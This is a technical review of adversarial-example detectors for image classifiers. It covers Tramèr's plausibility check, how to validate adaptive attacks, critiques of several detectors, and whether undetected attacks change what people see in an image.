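More data and computing power don't help a detector if the classes themselves are too close. Suppose a truck image and an airplane image lie within ε of each other, and the detector accepts both with the right labels. An attacker who can change an image by up to ε can turn the truck image into the airplane image, and the detector will accept the result as an airplane. The same attack works in reverse, so the detector is robust on neither image. A detector can be robust on at most one of them, and only by rejecting or mislabelling the other, which is already an error.

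Test images from different classes that lie within ε of each other limit a detector's robust accuracy. If 40% of the test images formed such pairs, for example, the detector would fail on at least one image in each pair, so its robust accuracy with detection could not exceed 80%.

An ordinary classifier has this problem with images up to 2ε apart because it must give the point halfway between them a single label. A detector can reject that point, so it has the problem only with images up to ε apart.

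The limit matters little for clear photographs at 8/255, but some published tests have used budgets well past it. Raghuram and colleagues tested their nearest-neighbour detector on MNIST digits against an adaptive attack with a Euclidean budget of 8.9. They reported that the detector missed at most 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of at most 20%. Tramèr points out that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, so the attack used in the test must have been far from the strongest possible.

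### The plausibility check

Most papers report separate error rates rather than robust accuracy with detection. Tramèr combines them:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false positives} + \text{missed attacks})$$

The system fails on an image if it mislabels the clean version, rejects the clean version, or accepts an attacked version with the wrong label. The sum counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two ways, so the true robust accuracy may be higher than the bound.

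On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a clean error of 5% and a false positive rate of up to 20%, and it missed up to 19% of attacks at a Euclidean distance of 4. These figures amount to a claimed robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. So either the detector was a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack used to evaluate it was too weak.

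Tramèr did the same calculation for 14 published defences. The table compares those covered earlier in this history of detectors with classifiers from 2019 to 2021.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Robust accuracy the detector claims at ε | Comparison classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5, maximum norm | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
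| Nearest neighbours (Raghuram and colleagues) | MNIST | 8.9, Euclidean | at least 74% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 4.0, Euclidean | at least 56% | 10% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255, maximum norm | at least 81% | 59% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum norm | at least 66% | 79% |

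The claims made for 12 of the 14 defences implied a classifier more robust than any that Tramèr knew of. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The reported rates therefore do not show how the defences would perform against a determined attacker, though the researchers could fairly say that they never claimed to stop every attack.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. The performance claimed for the noise test was lower than what the comparison classifier achieved, so the calculation gave no reason to doubt the claim. But Hosseini and colleagues, among others, got nearly all their attacks past the test.

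The comparison figures in this table also go out of date, so anyone who applies the check to a new detector needs the best current robust accuracy at half the detector's budget, from a leaderboard such as RobustBench.

### Whether a slow classifier is easier to build

A defender might answer that the theorem only yields a classifier too slow to use, and that slow robust classifiers may be much easier to build than fast ones. If so, a good detector would not imply surprising progress.

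The theorem gives an explicit recipe for turning an already trained detector into a robust classifier without more data. The mere existence of a robust classifier would be no surprise, since people recognise slightly altered photographs without trouble. Tramèr says that nobody knows whether unlimited computing makes such a classifier easier to obtain, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a robust classifier for a simple artificial task needs more training data than an ordinary one, however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new images. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computing only when it labels an image, which should help less than unlimited computing during training.

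In some artificial problems built from cryptography, robust classification is possible but requires an impractical amount of computing. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is like this, because human vision does it efficiently.

Unlimited computing clearly helps with certified robustness, because a computer could in principle check every image in a neighbourhood. Even so, the published results for CIFAR-10 closely match the factor of two. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

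The theorem therefore cannot rule out a detector that far outperforms classifiers at half its perturbation budget, but such a result needs unusually strong evidence.

Rejection can still bring a moderate gain. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines it with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, attacked or not, before choosing a classifier. In the paper's theory, the classifier rejects any image within ε/3 of a class boundary, and the guarantee requires that some classifier be perfectly robust at 2ε/3. An earlier method using transduction alone required perfect robustness at 2ε, so adding rejection allows perturbations three times as large on the same data. But the procedure may find no suitable classifier, and the version the researchers tested on real networks only approximates it.

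That version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the paper cites. Because the system may reject images, it is more informative to compare it with a classifier at 4/255, where Tramèr's 2021 figure was already about 79%. The theorem does not strictly apply to a system that adjusts itself to the test images, but the 73.9% is believable by this standard.

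### Checking the attack

An evaluation of a detector first needs an adaptive attack that targets the classifier and the detector together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, add that it should verify the perturbation limits and report how often the attack succeeds, so that nobody mistakes a failed attack for a good defence.

Running the same attack with no limit on the perturbation size shows whether its search works, as it did in Sehwag and colleagues' test of the calibrated classifier. The success rate should be close to 100%. If it stops at 50%, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that certainly exist.

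Another way to test the search is to give it a problem with a known solution. A tester can take an airplane photograph that the detector accepts and perturb it by 8/255 until the classifier labels it a truck. The attack then starts from this perturbed copy. A solution exists because the original photograph is within 8/255 of the copy, has the label "airplane" and passes the detector. If the attack cannot find any solution, it is too weak to provide much evidence about harder cases.

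Such a test would also catch a wrong sign in the attack's loss. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trains several networks to imitate the features of a pre-trained network on clean images, and treats poor imitation as evidence of an attack. Rojas reports that this detector was the only one to withstand an attacker with full knowledge on two of four datasets, and that every detector failed on the other two. As printed, the attack minimises the loss for the target label minus a multiple of the anomaly score, which would make the image look more anomalous. The printed update rule instead increases this function, which would lower the anomaly score but move the image away from the target label. The code may well have the signs right, and running the attack on a case with a known solution would show whether it does.

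Finally, a script that shares no code with the attack should load the saved images, measure the perturbation again, confirm that every pixel value is valid, and rerun the classifier and detector. A mistake can make the perturbation too small as well as too large. For example, many networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack applies an 8/255 limit after the division, the limit on the original pixels is only 2/255, so the detector is tested against a weaker attack than intended.

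### The transport detector

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, follow an image's path through the hidden layers. Their detector is for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a change $r_m$ to the hidden representation:

$$h_{m+1} = h_m + r_m(h_m)$$

Images of one class should take similar paths, so an attacked image of a truck that switches to the path of another class should take at least one unusual step. For each block, the detector records the squared length of the step, divided by its number of entries, and the cosine of the angle between the step and a vector of ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked. Karkar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the total squared length of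 the steps, which makes the paths of clean images more similar.

On CIFAR-10, with the penalty, the detector caught every AutoAttack image that fooled the network at a budget of 0.03. Its false positive rate was 1.5%, and the network's clean error was 6.5%. If the detector did as well against worst-case attacks, robust accuracy would be at least 92%. That would imply a classifier with 92% robust accuracy at half that budget, 0.015, which is just under 4/255. The best figure Tramèr knew of at 4/255 was about 79%. Karkar and colleagues do not claim worst-case robustness, because the attacker in that test knew nothing of the detector.

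They also tried two adaptive attacks, both starting from adversarial examples that the detector had caught. The first used only the detector's accept-or-reject decisions to search for a changed image that kept the wrong label and passed. It got 16.5% of 1,700 caught examples past the detector on the ordinary network and 6.8% on the network trained with the penalty, compared with 25.7% and 12.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. The second attack relied on knowing which numbers the detector uses. It first looked for a set of numbers that the forest would accept, then changed the image to produce them. This worked for 14% of the caught examples on the network trained with the penalty.

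The evidence does not justify Karkar and colleagues' confidence that detection falls to 85% at worst and that adaptive attacks do not easily get around the detector. They state no perturbation budget for either attack. If the perturbation was unlimited, success rates of 14% and 16.5% are a sign that the search failed, because the attack could have turned the input into a real photograph of the target class, which would pass. The detector's random forest has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, and Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better. An attacker could also train a small neural network to imitate the forest and follow that network's gradient. They did not attack their best detector, which combines one forest for each class with a general one, though they expect it to be harder to fool.

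### GraphRectify

A detector that reads hidden layers normally stops working when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network's layers produce different values. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to carry the detector over to the new classifier. Their detector condenses each of four stages of the network into a vector of 128 numbers, measures how similar the four vectors are, and passes the vectors and similarities to a small network that scores the image. When the classifier changes, most of the detector stays the same. Only the part that produces the four vectors is retrained, along with a small correction that uses the old classifier's vectors for the same image as a guide.

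Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of classifier on three datasets. Their attacks had a budget of 8/255 and were designed to fool both the new classifier and the detector. Reusing the old detector unchanged gave an average AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing. Training a new detector from scratch gave 0.840, and GraphRectify gave 0.877. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch did better than GraphRectify, at 0.789 against 0.764.

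The results for the separate attacks raise a doubt about the 0.877.

| Attack on classifier and detector | Steps | AUROC of GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
| Self-adjusting PGD | 100 | 0.912 |

A longer search within the same budget should evade the detector at least as well as a single step, but here the single step did best. One possible reason is that every attack weighted the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equally, so a long attack may waste most of its steps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Another is that the one-step attack may fool the classifier less often, and AUROC also counts attacked images that still get the right label. Attacks with different weights, or with the orthogonal steps of Bryniarski and colleagues, would help decide between these explanations.

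Results from *Learning to Verify*, by the same two researchers, add to the doubt. They attacked a simpler detector, a logistic regression on hidden activations, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.03. GraphRectify scored above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 in most settings, although it was trained only on attacks against the classifier, not against the detector itself. Nothing in its design obviously explains so large a difference.

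Tramèr's calculation does not reveal the problem. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify correctly classified 70.8% of the images as clean or adversarial. If half of them were clean, its false positive rate and its share of missed attacks add up to about 58%. Adding a clean error of 15% gives an implied robust accuracy of only about 27%, which is plausible. The evaluation includes no Euclidean attack, no test with an unlimited budget and no case with a known solution. Vashagh and Razavi-Far converted the perturbation limits to account for each dataset's pixel scaling, so the mistake with the standard deviation should not apply.

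### A separately trained verifier

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. When the classifier labels an image $\hat{y}$, the anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the same label:

$$A(x) = 1 - p_{\text{verifier}}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

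The verifier learns to give images altered by PGD their original labels. PGD alters the images to make the classifier choose a wrong label, to make the verifier miss the right one, and to make the hidden activations resemble those of the wrong class. For the third aim, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute an activation signature for each class, which consists of up to 256 late-layer activations and their normal values. They choose the activations that best separate real members of the class from attacked images with the same label. The system uses the signatures only during training.

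The next table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when PGD attacked each detector directly at 8/255.

| Detector | Share of successful attacks on the classifier that passed |
|---|---|
| Verifier trained with signatures | 57.2% |
| Verifier trained without signatures | 51.1% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% |
| Softmax probability | 99.4% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% |

Two further attacks, a self-adjusting PGD and a version of AutoAttack followed by PGD, succeeded against the verifier with signatures 57.5% and 57.1% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but all three attacks end by following similar gradients, so they could share a weakness. A Carlini–Wagner attack with a Euclidean limit of 3.0 succeeded 95.6% of the time, but that limit is six times the usual 0.5, so the result does not show how the verifier would do at the usual limit.

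This evaluation is the most careful of the three. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector through its own score and confirmed that each image they counted had the target label and stayed within the limit. They did not report a test with an unlimited budget or a known solution. Every attack aimed at a label fixed in advance, and an attacker who could choose the easiest of the nine wrong labels would probably succeed more often.

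The result is believable partly because it is modest. The classifier's clean error was 7.0%, the false positive rate was 5.6%, and the detector missed 57.2% of attacks, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 30%. It can hardly be more than 42%, because over half of the correctly classified images have an attack that fools the classifier and evades the detector. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier from 2017 had 44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget without a detector, although it labelled only 87% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% here.

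Nearly all of the verifier's strength comes from adversarial training too. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the attacked images from its training, 99.8% of attacks got past it. The signatures, the one part of the method that uses hidden representations, made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly worse at detecting attacks.

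## The argument that an undetected attack must change what the image shows

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a truck so that the classifier labels it "airplane" and the detector doesn't flag it. The attack would normally count as a success. But if the attacker had to change the photograph so much that people also see an airplane, the classifier's label matches what they see, and it has not been fooled. Qin (2020), in *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, calls such an attack deflected and argues that a defence can pressure attackers to produce images of this kind.

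If every undetected attack were deflected, a detector's misses would be harmless. The claim depends on what people see in the images the detector misses, and the usual description of those images is ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "semantically meaningful"

Researchers may call a perturbation "semantically meaningful" for any of three reasons. The table gives an example of each for a truck photograph that the classifier now labels "airplane".

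| Meaning | Example | What people answer | Is "airplane" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-changing perturbation | The truck's body becomes a fuselage with wings | Airplane | No |
| Recognisable features | A faint wing appears across the side of the truck | Truck | Yes |
| Natural change | The truck turns from red to green | Truck | Yes |

The classifier is right to output the target label only if the perturbation has changed the image's class. Such a perturbation must pass the strictest test, which is that people who have not seen the original choose the target label. Someone who compares the attacked image with the original, or looks at an enlarged picture of the difference, may notice a wing and still call the whole image a truck. Airplane-like patterns in a perturbation are therefore weak evidence that the attack has changed the class.

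Researchers use the word "semantic" in opposite ways. Qin asks whether an attack has moved an image into another semantic class, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, use the word for attacks after which the image still shows the same object.

### Changing the colours of an image

Hosseini and Poovendran define a semantic adversarial example as an image $x^*$ made from $x$ such that

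$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

where $\Omega$ stands for human vision and $F$ for the classifier. The definition contains no perturbation budget. An attacker may change every pixel a great deal, provided that people still recognise the same object.

Their attack changes only the colours. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). It then shifts the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, without changing the value. For example, shifting the hue a third of the way round the wheel turns a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) into a green one of (40, 200, 40). This changes two of the pixel's numbers by 160 levels, 20 times the usual limit, but leaves the outlines in the picture intact.

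The attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image, starting with no change in saturation and gradually allowing larger ones, and stops at the first shift that fools the classifier. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
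| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first random hue fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of the images. The attacker could also force a chosen wrong label 35.4% of the time, so a typical image could be shifted in colour to get about three of the nine wrong labels.

Adversarial training at 8/255 gave almost no protection, which is unsurprising because the colour shifts are far outside that budget. Training on colour shifts helped a lot, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect that network to remain vulnerable to other natural changes. They relied on a finding from psychology that people name objects mainly by shape, rather than asking people to label the shifted images. This seems safe enough for trucks and airplanes.

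A green truck labelled "airplane" is a successful attack, though it looks nothing like an airplane. Hosseini and Poovendran expected such images to get past defences that filter out added noise, but did not try them on a detector. They also note that an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong meets their definition with no perturbation at all. Detectors accept about 95% of clean images, including some that the classifier gets wrong. An argument that every undetected error involves a change of class would therefore fail even without an attack. The argument can only cover small perturbations of photographs that the classifier originally labelled correctly.

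### The argument, premise by premise

For a detector that reads hidden layers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The detector accepts an image with the label "airplane" only if its hidden representation is typical of airplanes.
2. Only images that people would call airplanes produce such representations.
3. People would therefore call every accepted image an airplane, so an attack that turns an accepted truck into an accepted "airplane" has changed the class.

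The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Many detectors do not satisfy premise 1, though it may look true by design. A network trained to recognise attacked images, such as Metzen and colleagues' detector, has no description of a typical airplane, so it may accept anything that differs from the attacks in its training data.

Even a detector that measures distance from the airplane class can accept representations that no airplane has. Suppose a hidden layer has 512 entries, and the representations of airplanes follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. The Mahalanobis scores of clean airplanes then average 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate rejects anything above about 566. The detector accepts a representation equal to the class average, which scores zero, even though typical airplanes lie far from the average in high dimensions and fewer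 than one clean airplane in 10,000 would score below 400. A defender can fix this by also rejecting scores that are too low, and can add further tests, so careful design could make premise 1 nearly true.

Premise 2 is harder to ensure, because the defender has no direct control over it. A classifier has to discard information, since a red truck and a green truck should get the same label. Premise 2 holds if the classifier discards only what people also ignore when they name an object. Otherwise, an attacker can change the image in ways that matter to people without changing the representation, or change the representation while people see the same object.

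With a single linear layer, an attacker can match another image's representation without changing what the image shows. For example, a layer that turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 numbers responds to changes along only 512 directions. An attacker can give a truck image exactly the representation of an airplane image by changing it only along those directions. If they are unrelated to the difference between the two images, they contain about one sixth of its squared length. The altered image is then still separated from the airplane image by about five sixths of the original squared difference, so it will probably look like a damaged picture of a truck. Training gives a real network better directions than these, but experiments are needed to measure how much better.

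Some attacks on ordinary networks contradict the conclusion. Bryniarski and colleagues got every attacked image past four detectors at 8/255, a budget at which people normally still see the original object. One could reply that premise 1 is false for those detectors because they accepted too much. That reply is weaker against the attack by Kaya and colleagues, which kept the representations within the normal range at every layer, as far as a test on 100 images could show. For those networks, premise 2 is more likely than premise 1 to be false.

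### Model metamers

Premise 2 can also be tested without a detector or an attack. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at some layer of a network, but need not look like the photograph.

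Feather and colleagues made one by starting with random noise and using gradient descent on the pixels to bring its activations closer to the photograph's. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of training images and the network gave the result and the photograph the same label. As in the attack that copies a natural image's representation, a good match at one layer carries over to all later layers.

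People then saw either a natural photograph or a metamer and chose one of 16 categories for it, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues' first experiment had 22 participants and covered five networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People were worse at recognising metamers made from later layers, and were close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs.

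Five networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels and networks trained on images altered to make a classifier rely less on texture and more on shape. At the late layers, the participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern either, so people were not seeing some other object.

This refutes premise 2 for any detector that reads only the late layers of these networks. A noise-like image with the late-layer activations of an airplane photograph would get the label "airplane" and pass the detector, although people would not see an airplane in it. A metamer's early-layer activations generally differ from the photograph's, so a detector that also reads early layers might reject it. Feather and colleagues set no perturbation budget, and their metamers are far from any natural photograph. A defender could therefore narrow the premise to images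 within 8/255 of a natural photograph.

#### Whether adversarial training repairs premise 2

If robust networks respond to the features that people use, people should find the networks' metamers easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues found this in all five adversarially trained vision networks that they tested first. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. Making an ordinary network's metamers smoother improved recognition somewhat, but less than adversarial training did.

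Metamers from the late layers of the robust networks were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Feather and colleagues add that the 16-way choice overstates how recognisable the metamers are, because people can often pick the right category for a severely distorted picture.

More robustness also does not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version that removed fine detail before each reduction in image size had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled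 on the visual cortex. High robust accuracy is therefore not enough to establish premise 2 without showing people the images.

When other networks recognised a metamer, people usually did too. Much of what a network wrongly ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, so a defender could use a second network to reject many of the metamers made for the first. But an attacker who knew about the second network could try to match both.

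*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that a network represents in nearly the same way as a given photograph, and compares them with metamers made with Feather and colleagues' own code. When the images were matched at the late layers of an ordinary network, other networks recognised the images from this search far more often than the metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the original photographs. The recognition test used networks rather than people, but the result suggests that a metamer's noise-like appearance comes partly from the search that produced it.

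This does not make premise 2 true. The premise requires that all images sharing a representation be recognisable, but they include both recognisable and unrecognisable ones. An attacker can use any search that finds the unrecognisable ones.

### Redrawing the image from the hidden layers

A defender could instead require the hidden representation to contain enough information to redraw the image. The detector compares the redrawn image with the input and rejects the input if they differ too much. *DARCCC* (2018) proposed this for capsule networks, whose last hidden layer contains one group of units, called a capsule, for each class. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length is the score of the class and whose entries describe how the object looks, such as its slant or thickness. A second network, the decoder, redraws the input from the vector of the highest-scoring capsule.

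The comparison rules out the metamers that looked like noise. Write $r(v)$ for the image that the decoder draws from the vector $v$, and let the detector reject any input farther than $\theta$ from its redrawn version. If a natural airplane image $x_t$ and some other image $x'$ produce the same vector and both pass, then

$$\lVert x' - x_t\rVert \le \lVert x' - r(v)\rVert + \lVert r(v) - x_t\rVert \le 2\theta$$

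Two accepted images with the same vector are therefore at most $2\theta$ apart. If a noise image had an airplane's vector, the decoder would produce an airplane, and the detector would reject the noise because it looks nothing like the decoder's output.

Protecting the class as well requires an airplane capsule that can draw only airplanes. Otherwise an attacked truck could get the label "airplane" while the airplane capsule draws a truck. This requirement replaces premise 2 with a narrower claim about the decoder, and that claim is not quite true either. In one of Qin's examples, the network labels an attacked 4 as a 3, but the capsule for 3 draws something that the network itself labels 4.

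Qin's defence looks for this kind of disagreement. Let $r_k$ be the image drawn from the capsule for class $k$, and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. The defence rejects an input $x$ if it fails any of three tests:

1. The global threshold test requires $\lVert r_{\hat{y}} - x\rVert_2$ to be below a fixed limit. This is the comparison described above.
2. The local best test requires $r_{\hat{y}}$ to be closer to $x$ than the images drawn from all the other capsules. It would reject the attacked 4 if the capsule for 4 drew it better than the capsule for 3.
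3. The cycle-consistency test gives $r_{\hat{y}}$ to the classifier and requires the label to be $\hat{y}$ again. It rejects the attacked 4 because the redrawn image gets the label 4, not 3.

The last test requires training the network with a loss term that encourages consistent labels. Without that term, the test rejected 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

### The two-stage attack

*DARCCC* reported that an attacker who accounted for the redrawn image could defeat its test, but often could not pass the test and still get the desired wrong label. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) developed a two-stage attack, and Qin extended the attack to all three tests.

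Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step towards the target label. A further step then changes the image to reduce

$$\alpha_1 \lVert r_{\hat{y}} - x'\rVert_2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha_2}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne\hat{y}} \lVert r_k - x'\rVert_2 \;+\; \alpha_3\, L(\theta, r_{\hat{y}}, \hat{y})$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and, in the last term, θ again stands for the network's weights. The three terms correspond to the three tests. They bring the winning capsule's drawing closer to the input, push the other capsules' drawings away from it, and make the classifier give the winning drawing the same label. Taking the steps separately got more images past the tests than minimising one combined loss, much as Bryniarski and colleagues found with other detectors.

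The next table gives the share of attacks that made the network choose the target label, whether or not the tests caught them. The budget for PGD and the two-stage attack was 16/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A black-box attacker knew the network's design but not its weights.

| Attack | SVHN, white-box | SVHN, black-box | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box |
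|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.6% | 1.7% | 78.0% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 96.0% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 15.5% |
| Two-stage attack | 69.0% | 37.0% | 46.8% | 12.9% |

On SVHN, the white-box attacker's success rate fell from 96.0% to 69.0% when the attack also had to evade the tests. Qin attributes this drop to the need to avoid detection. On CIFAR-10, the drop was only 2.5 percentage points.

The black-box columns give some further evidence that the attack on SVHN was adding real features of the target class. SVHN images made to pass the tests fooled a network with unknown weights more often than ordinary PGD images did, although the white-box attack had become weaker. Strokes of a real digit would have this effect, because every network trained on digits responds to them. On CIFAR-10, images made to pass the tests transferred slightly less well than ordinary PGD images, so there is no comparable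 evidence for that dataset.

Qin also found that attacks on the capsule network, unlike attacks on convolutional networks, succeed more often when the original image looks like the target class. For example, it should be easier to turn a 3 into an 8 than into a 1, because a 3 is shaped more like an 8. Many of the successful adversarial images in *Detecting and Diagnosing* resembled members of the target class, and the paper suggested that people might mislabel them too.

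### What people saw in the house numbers

Qin tested this by asking people recruited online to label SVHN images with a digit from 0 to 9. The images came at random from five groups: clean images, undetected white-box and black-box attacks on the capsule network, and successful white-box and black-box PGD attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255. Participants did not know the purpose of the study and had no time limit. Five people labelled each of the 1,500 images.

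People chose the attacker's target label 69.7% of the time for black-box attacks that fooled the capsule network and passed its tests, compared with 14.3% for black-box attacks on the ordinary network. This is good evidence that perturbations that change an image's class can make up most of what gets past a defence. Participants saw each image without the original, so the study measured what the attacked images themselves looked like to people.

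But the percentages cover only images to which all five people gave the same label, and an attack that half turns a 3 into an 8 is likely to make them disagree. As a hypothetical example, suppose all five agreed on 150 of 300 attacked images and gave 105 of those the target label. The published figure would be 70%, although only 35% of the attacked images had clearly changed class.

The share was also lower for white-box attacks, which weakens the argument considerably because white-box attackers have full knowledge of the defence. Attackers without the weights succeed only with images that also fool a network they were not made for, and this favours images with real features of the target digit. Attackers with the weights can exploit peculiarities of the particular network they are attacking.

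The comparison with the ordinary network is also not quite even. The ordinary network's group contained only PGD images, which no detector had filtered, while the capsule network's group also included images from the two-stage attack. The different mix of attacks may explain some of the gap between 14.3% and 69.7%.

The budget also matters. At 16/255, an attacker can brighten a digit by 16 levels and darken the wall behind it by 16, which is enough to erase a digit that is 32 levels darker than the wall. An attacker can therefore erase or redraw a low-contrast house number much more easily than a truck. Even some attacks on the ordinary network changed the digit that people saw. Qin concludes that limiting a norm does not guarantee that an image keeps its class, and the labels support that conclusion for this dataset and budget.

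If an attack changes the class an image shows, the original label is no longer correct, and it is unfair to count the network's answer as an error. The usual undetected rate does count it, so it overstates the number of real mistakes for a defence that deflects many attacks. Even after correcting for this, the claim that an undetected attack *must* change the class does not hold. Among the undetected black-box attacks on which people agreed, people did not choose the target label for 30.3%, and the share was higher when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

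### The CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, undetected attacks did not reliably resemble the target class. The defence still performed much better than the detectors that read logits. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, 28.9% of two-stage attacks fooled the network and passed all the tests, whereas Hosseini and colleagues got nearly all their attacks past the noise test and the neural network that reads the same logits.

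Most of that advantage came from the classifier rather than the tests. The two-stage attack produced the target label in 46.8% of cases, so about 62% of the images that fooled the network also passed the tests. An ordinary convolutional network would have given the target label to nearly all the attacked images.

Tramèr's plausibility check gives no reason to reject these figures. The network labelled 92.6% of clean images correctly, so its clean error was 7.4%, and

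$$1 - (0.074 + 0.05 + 0.289) \approx 0.59$$

A 59% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 implies that a classifier exists with 59% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the roughly 79% that Tramèr cites.

However, the 28.9% is for attacks aimed at one fixed label, whereas an image counts toward robust accuracy only if it resists attacks aimed at all nine wrong labels. If the attack on each label succeeded independently 28.9% of the time, at least one would succeed on 95% of images, and the formula would guarantee nothing. The true figure is probably below 95%, because an image that resists one label tends to resist others, but 59% is still too high an estimate of robust accuracy when the attacker can choose any wrong label.

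There are also signs that a better attack exists. Qin trained the network to classify, redraw and label its own drawings consistently. None of these aims involves attacked images, and networks trained without such images normally have almost no robust accuracy, yet PGD at 8/255 failed on half of the CIFAR-10 images. Qin checked that PGD and the two-stage attack reached a 100% success rate when the budget exceeded 50/255, but this check counted images that fooled the classifier, so it gives little evidence of whether the search could also get past the tests.

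The weights in the second stage support the same conclusion. Qin set $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = 20$ because these values let the most images through. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the attack does not directly try to pass the local best test, which on SVHN caught more of the two-stage attacks than the cycle-consistency test did. Giving that test any weight made the attack worse. Qin's explanation is that the capsules share information about the background, so a change that improves the winning capsule's drawing tends to improve the others too. Bryniarski and colleagues designed their orthogonal steps for this sort of conflict, which might let an attacker pass the local best test without drawing anything a person would recognise as the target.

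## What people see in attacks on strongly defended models

On images of house numbers, many of the attacks that got past Qin's capsule network added strokes of the target digit. Similarly, when an attacker changes a photograph until a classifier trained to resist attacks gives it a new label, the change often contains shapes that people associate with that label. A strong enough defence might therefore force attackers to change what the image shows. Testing this requires showing attacked images to people, which only a few studies have done.

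### Perceptually aligned gradients

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a truck by following a classifier's gradient towards "airplane" for many steps, with a budget large enough for the change to be visible. With an ordinary classifier, the result is a grainy picture of a truck, but with an adversarially trained one, airplane-like parts begin to appear. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if following them adds features that a person recognises as belonging to the target class.

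*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing the effect in adversarially trained networks, and Santurkar and colleagues with then using it to generate simple images with only a robust classifier.

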